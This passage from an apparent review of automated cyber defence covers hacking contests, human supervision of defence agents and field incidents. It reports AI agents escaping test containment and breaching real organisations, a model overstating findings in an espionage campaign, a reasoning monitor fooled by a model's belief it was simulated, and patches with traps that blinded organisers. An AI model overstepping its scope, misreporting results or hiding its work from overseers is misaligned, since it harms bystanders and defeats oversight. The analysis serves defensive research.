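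These recalculations assume that the rivals would have behaved the same way whatever Mechanical Phish did. The assumption is weak when opponents adapt, and Team Shellphish concedes that some rivals may have held back attacks because everyone had already patched. But it may be roughly right here because these opponents were so rigid.

The other teams, which Price and colleagues do not name, also had problems with their rules. One system patched only after a break-in, which was close to the best approach. But at the last minute its builders had removed the code for handling poor availability, so it left broken patches in place even when feedback showed that a service was completely unusable. Another system replaced some working attacks with random guesses, which then failed.

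The designers let everyone see the patched programs in the hope that systems would find new flaws that their rivals' patches had introduced. Price and colleagues found no evidence that any team managed this. The rule instead encouraged deception. One team planted a fake flaw in most of its patches. The flaw looked easy to exploit but could not be reached on the competition hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Some teams hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied them, although no rival did.

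Mechanical Phish's patches also contained traps for analysis software. During the final, one of these traps froze the organisers' display when they tried to show an attack on a patched program. Measures meant to keep a rival from understanding a defender can therefore also keep its supervisors from understanding it. An organisation that lets an agent write its own patches would want to be able to read them, which limits how much of its work the agent can hide from attackers.

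### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, no longer included an opposing attacker. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic analysis of the contest, drew on the finalists' code and the organisers' database. Seven systems, now using large language models, searched real open-source software for flaws and tried to repair them. The organisers had planted most of these flaws. Each system had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The final ran for 142.7 hours, during which the teams had no access to their systems.

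A patch earned up to six points and an input that proved a flaw earned up to two, with less for late submissions. Nobody was using the software or trying to steal anything from it, so the systems did not have to weigh downtime against a repair, and leaving a flaw unpatched for a day only lost points. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs that all the teams had found, so rivals' discoveries could still expose a weak repair. But no system had to guess whether an attack was coming or keep a service running during one.

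Staying in operation still decided the result. Team Atlanta's system won with 392.8 points, nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up, and built most of its lead after its closest competitors had stopped functioning. The second-placed system, from Trail of Bits, showed no activity after phase three of the seven-phase final, and the third-placed system, from Theori, showed none after phase four. Another system generated more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. A different system had the second-highest score for finding flaws but earned few points for patches because of a bug in the component that submitted them.

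Theori would have come second if it had not lost 16.3 points for incorrect submissions, the largest such penalty in the final. The penalties were fairly mild, since a team could get half its submissions wrong and lose only about 6 per cent of its score. An organisation whose engineers had to read each bad patch would probably penalise errors more heavily.

To judge how hard the tasks were, Zhang, Park and colleagues tried some basic tools on the 63 planted flaws. A standard fuzzer, which feeds a program altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 of them. Two simple language-model agents, given a proof of each flaw, repaired 31 and 33. They conclude that a system that applied such basic methods reliably throughout the contest would have finished in the top three. Similarly, in 2016 a machine that did nothing could have beaten the third-placed system. In both contests, a good part of the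 ranking depended on engineering that had little to do with finding or fixing flaws.

Their test also gives a rare measure of what human review costs. The language models' fees for all the repairs came to about $341. Because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, two reviewers checked the patches that passed by hand, which took two person-weeks. At almost any salary, this review cost far more than the model fees. If that ratio holds elsewhere, people will be tempted to skip the review as patches get cheaper and rely more on the automatic tests.

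### Language-model agents in attack and defence

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) returned to contests with an opposing attacker, running 23 matches on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform for hackers. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team ran one agent to attack and one to defend. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model released in 2025, so newer models might do better in both roles. The defending agent had full control of its own machine, while the attacking agent knew only its target's network address. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and a team could earn up to 300 points for stealing flags and 200 for keeping its own services available.

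The 23 matches gave 46 attempts at each role. The defenders look much better or worse depending on what counts as success.

| Outcome | Share of 46 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept full availability | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

More than half of the defenders that patched something failed to keep their services fully available. Balassone and colleagues report that defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost availability points as a result. In one match, both defenders patched a flaw and neither attacker got in, yet the teams finished with 0 and 50 of the 200 availability points. In eight of the 11 matches that had a winner, the winner's flags did not decide the result. In this setting, defenders'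 own changes seem to have endangered their services at least as much as attackers did.

Balassone and colleagues tested the claim that AI favours attackers. Defenders did significantly better by the loosest standard, but the difference disappeared once they had to keep services running. The researchers interpret this as near-parity, but 46 attempts are too few to support so firm a conclusion. The true gap between attackers and defenders who kept full availability could be anywhere from about 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'.

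The standards for success also differed, since a defender had to satisfy up to three conditions while an attacker only had to get in. Only six of the 46 attackers stole a flag, and only one gained full control of the target. However, the defenders started with full control of their machines, and some may have avoided a breach because the attackers never found the flaw. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent software under test. The fall from 54.3 to 23.9 per cent is more reliable because it compares the same defenders under two definitions of success.

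These agents were less autonomous than the machines of 2016. People had to redirect them, for instance when an attacking agent kept failing with one tool and needed to try another, and the agents did not always follow the advice. This is a small but direct observation about directability, the property that CSET asks for. It comes from matches in which an operator had only a few agents to look after and watched them closely. The matches lasted just 15 minutes, which left the two sides little time to adapt to each other.

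### Speed without supervision

The Cyber Grand Challenge showed that machines can find, exploit and patch flaws for hours without human help. When it ended, the programme manager called it proof that defence at machine speed was possible. But the machines were not yet better than experts. Mayhem played human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference later that week and finished last of 15, although it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days.

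Most of the failures that decided these contests lasted long enough that people could have noticed and acted. Rubeus's slump lasted four rounds, or about 23 minutes. Mayhem's trouble went on for hours, and the systems that stopped in 2025 stayed down for the remaining phases of a six-day event. In the 2016 final, the teams sat within sight of the stage, but the rules forbade them to touch anything. In the qualifying round a year earlier, they had been allowed to monitor and restart their systems, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues note that this made a failure-proof design less necessary. A person who can restart a crashed defender provides useful oversight even if they could never approve each patch.

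People can also do more than restart a system. Team Shellphish's members played at DEF CON alongside Mechanical Phish, which tracked how they probed each program and used their inputs as starting points. More than half of the flaws the combined team found came from the machine building on human work.

Because the contest was air-gapped, a bad patch lost its team points but harmed nobody outside, and an attack could not spread to a bystander's computer. Within the contest, damage still crossed the boundaries that the designers had set. One team's attacks kept the target's processor busy after they had scored, which could slow unrelated services on the same machine. On a working network, those services might belong to a different department or a customer.

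The fixed rules also set how much an outage mattered compared with a break-in, which real organisations have to argue about. In 2016 a successful attack halved a service's score for the round, whatever the service did and whatever the attacker took, but the next round started fresh. The operating system stored no files, so an intruder had nowhere to hide and no way to stay. Stolen secrets were useless later because they changed each time the program started. Under these rules, leaving a known flaw open for a few rounds was often a good choice. It would be a much worse choice for the owner of a customer database, who cannot get stolen data back.

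As referees, the organisers ran each patched service through tests written by its author and sent the system the results. They also knew for certain which attacks had worked. Few real defenders have either kind of information, and specialists have criticised simulators for providing similar "magic" observations. The organisers' knowledge was also limited. *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), a summary by one of the organisers on the Dailydave mailing list, notes that at least five of the 20 compromised services had unintended flaws.

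Measuring the harm that a patch did was harder still. Availability scores for identical programs differed between teams by up to 1.6 percentage points before any team could have changed a service. Team Shellphish, which had the lowest score, calculates that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams could have shifted their relative scores by 3.2 per cent, more than the gap between second and third place. DARPA (2016) did not confirm third place until 7 August, three days after the final, even though the contest was over and it had complete records, identical starting conditions and a staff of verifiers.

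## Studies of people supervising cyber defence agents

The rules of the hacking competitions kept people away from the machines, so the results cannot show whether a supervisor would have noticed a crashed or misbehaving defence agent. Experiments with people could show this, but few involve supervision in the strict sense. In most, participants defend a network by hand, use a language model as an assistant, or give opinions about an imagined AI teammate.

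### People in the defender's place

*Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023) introduced a game in which a person replaces the blue agent in CybORG. The player sees a table of each machine's latest activity and known level of compromise, picks a machine, and chooses to monitor, analyse, remove or restore. The screen then shows how many points the player has lost.

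In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024), 120 people played against B-line or Meander, the two scripted attackers from CAGE. Each person played seven episodes of 25 steps. Players lost more points against B-line but improved more against it. The researchers compared the players with simulated defenders that decide by recalling similar past situations, a model of how people learn. The simulated defenders improved in a similar way over 2,000 episodes, but people learned more efficiently.

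Each player made only 175 decisions, so people can learn a fixed attacker's behaviour with far less practice than a trained agent needs. The conditions were easy, though, because no ordinary users generated false alarms and the game paused until the player moved. DDMLab's *Year in Review 2024* (2025), from the same Carnegie Mellon laboratory, lists a later experiment on teams that combine people with simulated defenders of this kind.

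In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 people played a game against an attacker that learned as it played, using deep Q-learning. The players worked in software or IT services and came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In each of 40 rounds, the player chose one of six points in a cloud network to protect while the attacker chose one to attack. All the players saw the payoffs and results, and half also saw forecasts of the attacker's next move, calculated partly from its current policy.

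Players with forecasts protected 85.9 per cent of the data and players without them protected 85.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study could reliably detect only fairly large effects. All scores were high because the attacker could take at most one point per round. Players also chose which version to join, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Players who had the forecasts finished in 378 seconds on average, compared with 460 for the others, so the forecasts may have changed how people worked. Players may have used them to judge faster, or stopped judging and just followed them. Aref and colleagues could not tell which, and suggest showing some wrong forecasts to find out. The same ambiguity would arise with any supervisor who starts approving an agent's actions more quickly.

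People also had habits that an opponent could learn. Players protected the same point again in about a third of rounds after a successful defence, but in only about a tenth after a failure, compared with the one in six expected from random choice. The automated defenders in the study showed no such pattern. A person who takes over from a predictable agent during an attack may therefore be predictable too.

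### What analysts delegate to AI

In working security operations centres, analysts mostly use AI as an assistant. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes 45 analysts at one organisation who sent 3,090 queries to the language model GPT-4 over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. The largest group of queries, 31 per cent, concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands. An analyst who asks for help with a command decides what to do with the answer, which is almost the reverse of supervising an agent that acts by itself.

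Many practitioners seem reluctant to hand detection and analysis over to AI. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) examined the views of 25 people in a range of operations-centre roles. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Over-reliance was a central concern. *Empirical Study on Automation, AI Trust, and Framework Readiness*, a survey of 194 US professionals, found broad support for updating incident-response frameworks to fit AI, and demand for decisions that people can audit. Its questions were mostly yes-or-no, so it is hard to tell how much authority respondents would hand over.

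In *Adapt and Overcome*, Hauptman and colleagues directly studied how much autonomy an agent should have. They gave 103 people ten short scenarios about an AI teammate in incident response, then interviewed 22 of them. They concluded that a team can set an agent's autonomy separately for each phase of its work, based on how predictable the tasks are and how far formal procedures cover them. Ghanem's criteria were harm, reversibility and time to review. Predictability is hard to rely on when the attacker learns, because a routine phase can become unpredictable without anyone noticing. The participants were also reacting to descriptions, and people may behave differently after a real agent has saved them work for a month or disconnected the wrong server.

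### An illustration: 600 actions an hour

Supervision of a fast agent could fail in at least four ways. Most of the evidence comes from outside cyber defence.

| Way of failing | Where researchers have measured it |
|---|---|
| Too many decisions to review | Cyber defence, but for alerts and not for an agent's actions |
| Automation bias, or accepting a machine's suggestion too readily | Mainly aviation, medicine and online experiments |
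| Loss of situational awareness | Monitoring tasks and team experiments outside cyber defence |
| Trust that no longer fits a changed agent | Only indirectly, in experiments outside cyber defence |

A hypothetical example shows the scale of the first problem. Suppose an agent proposes 600 actions an hour and a proper review takes two minutes. One person can check 30 actions an hour, or 5 per cent. Checking all of them would take 20 people working without a break. If every action had to wait for approval, a single reviewer's backlog would grow by 19 hours of work every hour.

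The figure of 600 actions an hour is realistic, since Du and Kiekintveld's agent makes 720 decisions an hour, although some of them are to do nothing. Two minutes per review may be too long for simple cases. Aref and colleagues' players took roughly ten seconds per choice, but they had only six options and no logs to investigate. Even at that speed, a reviewer would check only 360 actions an hour. The alert-screening survey lists HuntGPT, a chat interface for investigating anomalies, which cut investigation time by 37 per cent in a small evaluation. The same saving here would raise the share of actions a reviewer could check only from 5 to 8 per cent.

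The reviewer could instead let the agent act and check a random sample afterwards. If 60 of the 600 actions are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With six wrong actions the chance falls to 27 per cent, and with one it is 5 per cent. If the fault recurs six times an hour and the reviewer samples 30 actions each hour, the chance of catching it at least once in an eight-hour shift is about 92 per cent. Sampling would quickly expose a defender like KEEP, because more than half of its restores failed its own criterion. It would probably miss a single case of an agent wiping the wrong server, and a reviewer who did find it would do so only after the server had been wiped.

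A reviewer could also devote all 30 reviews to actions that are hard to undo. This is probably a better use of the time, but then nobody checks the minor, reversible actions, which can together cause an outage.

Another option is to have software group similar actions. If it sorts the 600 actions into 30 groups of 20, one person can consider every group. This works when the same reason justifies the whole group, as with 20 blocks against one hostile address, but not when 19 machines are ordinary laptops and the twentieth runs the payment system. The reviewer also depends on how the software sorts the actions, and may miss harm caused by a combination of actions in different groups. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a game with several AI agents in which results arrived late, and found that people misjudged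 which decision had caused a bad outcome. The game did not involve cyber defence, but an intrusion discovered weeks later would pose the same difficulty.

An agent can also reduce analysts' workload by closing the cases it classifies as harmless. The email-screening product in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) does this, so analysts normally never see a malicious email that the agent has wrongly cleared. In the trial, 167 analysts sorted 25 emails each. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons and had to judge the cleared emails as well. Another group worked without AI. A third received the emails in the agent's order but did not know that an AI was involved, which separates the benefit of the ordering from the influence of the verdicts. A live security centre could similarly have its analysts review a random share of the cases that the agent has closed.

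### Accepting too much or too little

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as by approving the isolation of a healthy server. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both from aviation and monitoring tasks. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI's labels were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Rejecting an agent's plan during an incident usually takes much more effort than approving it.

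Automation bias seems weaker among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks like those in their jobs, and three others with such experts found only weak evidence of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), researchers gave some wrong AI advice on an easy identification task to people at West Point, the US military academy, and to members of the public. The West Point group's odds of following the wrong advice were about 60 per cent lower, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

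*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* reports the opposite problem on a security task. In the study, 57 master's students in computer science judged recommendations from reports by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, and they tended to disagree with a recommendation when they believed it came from an AI. A supervisor with this attitude would block good actions and give the attacker more time. Students with more security expertise were more inclined to agree with the recommendations.

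Despite these results, I doubt that trained analysts are safe from automation bias, because the experts in these studies did not have 570 more decisions waiting. An overloaded analyst has a strong reason to hurry, much like an online worker paid by the task. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, notes that earlier research is mixed on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, and that the effect may depend on the task.

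Field data are hard to interpret for the same reason. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes researchers who spent more than a year inside an operations centre and built an AI companion for its analysts. During the last four months, analysts used the companion on real tickets and reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90 per cent of cases. The output may usually have been right, since most tickets in such centres are routine, or analysts may have accepted whatever the companion produced. Measuring how often they reused wrong output would help distinguish these explanations.

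*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports little research on how trust signals, such as confidence scores, affect analysts' decisions, especially where a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) similarly finds that evaluations focus on how well the system performs and do not establish how it changes analysts' decisions and accountability.

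### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations can raise trust. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a review that ranks explainability among the strongest influences on trust in human-AI teams. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people working on simulated loan approvals rated their trust at 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one. But higher trust helps only if the system is reliable, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong decision is worse than no explanation.

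The evidence on decisions is less favourable. Aref and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's advice without making the team more accurate. They also cite a study in which showing the AI's confidence helped when that confidence matched its accuracy and hurt otherwise. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

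*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) tested explanations that pointed to the exact lines of code behind each warning of a software flaw. Participants found the warnings easier to act on, but their trust ratings did not change. In the 24 interviews, some said following the trace through the code made them more confident in the verdict. Two said the annotations made the work easier but did not make the assessment more believable. Another trusted the tool on simple findings but expected it to invent an answer to a hard one. A good supervisor should react in roughly this way, using the explanation to find the evidence and then judging the evidence.

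*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four styles of explanation on simulated alerts and found that style affected people's trust, accuracy and workload. It also recorded how often people changed their first judgement after reading an explanation. That count is useful only alongside accuracy, since people can change a right answer to a wrong one.

An explanation that links a defence agent's isolation order to three log entries probably helps, because a person can open the entries. A fluent paragraph about the attacker's likely intentions is much harder to check. Attempts to explain CAGE agents showed that policies trained by reinforcement learning offer little of either kind of explanation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking reviewers to decide before they see the agent's choice also reduces over-reliance. But the reviewer then has to do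 the whole analysis each time, so this suits a small sample of decisions better than a long queue.

### Keeping track of a changing agent

Situational awareness means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The usual worry is that people lose it when they only watch a machine do the work, and the aviation and monitoring studies on missed problems support this. The results of *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021) are more mixed. Teams of people and AI scored higher on team situational awareness than all-human teams, and teams made up only of AI performed best. But people in mixed teams rated their shared understanding 58 per cent lower than people in all-human teams did. These participants were playing alongside the AI, and watching an agent through a dashboard may have a different effect.

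In cyber defence, the closest test took place at NATO's 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise in Tallinn. In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues report giving a prototype agent to three of six teams, chosen at random. Each team had to monitor a simulated local power grid and hinder the other teams. The researchers judged the agent's contribution from the teams' own reports and their systems' uptime. With three teams on each side, only a very large effect would stand out from ordinary differences between teams. Uptime is also a poor measure of operators' awareness, since a system can stay up while they misread what is happening.

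Supervisors need to understand the agent as much as the network. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* used a game in which people defended cities from missiles with help from an aiming agent that they could override. Some agents missed in a consistent direction and others missed at random. People trusted the predictable agents more and got better results with them, presumably because they could correct for an error they had seen before. Retraining can suddenly remove that advantage. The new version may be much worse, as happened with KEEP, and a supervisor's experience with the old version would not reveal the new one's faults.

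People can adjust when they notice a change. In a 60-person experiment reported in *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, Flathmann and McNeese found that people adapted to AI teammates even when those teammates changed. The analysts in the year-long field study also grew more comfortable trusting their AI companion, but they were shaping its behaviour themselves. A defence agent that retrains on last week's attacks may change in ways that nobody on the shift chose or saw.

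Sampling would reveal such a change slowly. Suppose an update doubles the agent's share of wrong actions from 2 to 4 per cent. The reviewer in the illustration would then find a wrong action about every 50 minutes instead of every 100, and would probably need at least a full shift to be sure that anything had changed. The agent would take 4,800 actions in that time. Trust can also lag when an agent improves, so that a supervisor keeps overruling it. Sometimes trust collapses, as Dotterrer and colleagues report happens when people see an agent act unethically, and the damage can then extend to the organisation that uses the agent.

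A search found no published experiment in which people supervised a defence agent while both the agent and its attacker kept learning, though one may exist. In Aref and colleagues' study, the attacker learned, but the players chose every move themselves. In Balassone and colleagues' study, operators redirected agents in live contests, but for only 15 minutes at a time. Aref and colleagues propose longer studies with professional defenders to test whether people adjust their reliance on forecasts as the attacker adapts. They estimate that detecting a small effect would take about 175 people in each group, more than in the whole phishing trial.

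## What has been observed on real networks

There is much more public evidence from working networks about automated attackers than about automated defenders. AI developers can read the logs of attacks that people run through their models, and several have published what they found. Organisations rarely publish how often their defensive software acts, or how often it acts wrongly.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

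Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the September 2025 attack that Dotterrer and colleagues cite. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a framework around Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, and used it to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

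Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the choice of which data to take. In Baum and Laux's terms, the attackers kept a human in the loop at those points and let the software run on its own between them.

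These approvals took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, the AI spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. If shorter jobs got shorter reviews, the operators spent about 3 to 6 per cent as long as the AI did.

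The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings, reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But trusting a false report usually wastes only some of an attacker's time, whereas it may lead a defender to disconnect its own users.

The framework adapted within a single engagement by adjusting its next requests to what it had already found, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone retrained the model. Anthropic has since studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concludes that orchestration, the ability to link many AI tasks into one operation, now separates the most dangerous users from the rest, and that technical skill no longer does.

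### Attacks since September 2026

Software for orchestrating attacks has since become easy to get. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* in November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen this rise in several sectors since September, but gives no figure. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", often with cheap open models. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security testing. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used for an October intrusion at the European Commission.

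The NCSC says these frameworks work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, cost little and learn instantly from failure. "Learning" here probably means trying something else when an attempt fails, which needs no retraining. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruder a foothold for later use.

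None of the weaknesses involved were new, and the agency believes standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. If so, much of the best defence against fast attackers is work that people can review at their own pace, such as withdrawing a forgotten access key. The attacks are also noisy and so easy to detect, but detection helps only if someone responds. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

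The fastest attacks leave no time for human approval. Darktrace, a security company, reports that an attacker exploited a vulnerable cloud system less than 120 seconds after its owner deployed it. This is a vendor's account of a single case, and ordinary scanning software can also find an exposed system quickly. But an analyst who took two minutes to review an alert would have been too late.

### Network tests with no active defenders

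The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures what such attackers can do against stronger networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a much harder network in December. The network's designers added stronger security controls and did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

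The models had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. The table combines run counts from *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) with times and costs from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
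| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

This network had automated endpoint protection, which is software that blocks suspicious activity on individual machines, but no security operations centre and no human or AI incident response. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Zorz adds that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users. However, AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

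Even the fastest run took about five hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. An attacker may act many times a minute and still need most of a day to reach its goal, so a staffed security centre could have had several chances to intervene. It is unknown whether staff would have noticed anything. AISI pointed out that models in the April tests were not penalised for actions that would trigger alerts. An attacker that had to stay hidden might go more slowly, or fail. These results show that models can get past strong fixed defences, but they don't show how models would perform against a defender that responds.

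### Test agents that entered real systems

In 2026, several models under test attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the test. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had breached some of its systems. According to Willison, the company did not yet know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model bypassed their containment, reached the internet and affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first reported.

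Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and the company found a fourth in August. All four occurred during capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

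| Model | How it misjudged the boundary | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was the target, because the fictional one had the same name | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Concluded that the real internet was a simulation | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran |
| Internal research model | Concluded that it was on a replica of the internet | Broke into a company's system, then stopped on realising it was real |
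| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had false information about their surroundings. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its later assessment, Anthropic concedes that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

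The evidence for this second view comes partly from reruns, in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In simulated versions of these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time in one exercise. Two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30 per cent of the time.

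Bad information cannot explain every unsanctioned action. In an AISI test of Mythos 5, the testers deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

All these models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that normally block cyber misuse. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A defence agent has a different job, but it must also judge which systems belong to its organisation, and its information can be wrong. For example, an outdated inventory may list a server that now belongs to a supplier. An agent that pursued an intruder onto somebody else's machine would harm a bystander, and doing so across a border could add to the risk of escalation between states.

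The safest limit is one that the agent's reasoning cannot affect. A sentence in the instructions did not keep these models off the internet, but Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Reading an agent's reasons is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three main incidents, and the monitors that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A human reviewer could make the same mistake.

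### What automated defences do in the field

The automated responses now in wide use are narrower than those in the simulators. When Microsoft's Defender has high confidence in a detection, it can cut a compromised computer off from others on the network or disable a user's account without waiting for approval. Staff can reverse the action afterwards. Darktrace's product learns what normal traffic looks like on each customer's network and can block traffic that departs from it, with or without a person's confirmation. These products mainly learn how to recognise trouble, and their possible responses come from a short list that people wrote.

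Microsoft has advertised that its software disrupts a ransomware attack in about three minutes on average. That would be fast enough to help in an intrusion lasting hours, but too slow for the two-minute case that Darktrace describes. Microsoft's figure also covers only successful interventions, and a buyer would need to know how often the software disconnected a healthy machine. Independent measurements of such errors on live networks are scarce.

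The Mythos 5 incident offers a rare outside view of containment. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour. This protected later users, but the 15 systems had already run the package. One was an automatic scanner that a security company used to check new packages for malware. The model's code stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

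People were no better at detecting intrusions. Anthropic's July report described attacks on three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

False alarms have also caused serious harm when the defending software did not learn. In April 2010, a faulty update led McAfee's antivirus software to quarantine a normal part of Windows XP, and many computers then crashed or restarted repeatedly. The software handled the file as its designers intended it to handle a detected threat, and nobody had to approve the quarantine.

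AI developers face the same trade-off when they monitor their own agents. Anthropic found that classifiers that block dangerous actions by coding agents in one of its products would have stopped two of its three main incidents. Three cases are too few to establish a detection rate, and they don't measure how often the classifiers would interrupt legitimate work.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest recent failure of defensive software occurred on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent customers' Windows computers a faulty update to Falcon, its protection software, with new instructions for spotting suspicious behaviour. No attacker or learning agent was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already crashed 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

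CrowdStrike's own analysis found that the crash happened because the update called for 21 inputs, while the software on each machine supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read memory it should not have, and because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. An error in the program that checked updates before release let this one through.

Many customers had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon so that others would find the faults first. That setting did not cover this kind of update, which went to everyone at once. Withdrawing the update did not fix machines that had already crashed, many of which a technician had to repair by hand. An action that is easy for a company to reverse can therefore have effects that are very hard for its customers to undo.

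A vendor that sent a newly trained defence policy to all its customers would run the same risk. Releasing it to 1 per cent of machines first would limit the damage, and CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after the outage. Staged releases work well for faults that crash a computer immediately, but a retrained policy that had become weak against one type of attacker could run normally in the trial group for weeks, until such an attacker appeared.

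### Why defenders use AI less freely than attackers

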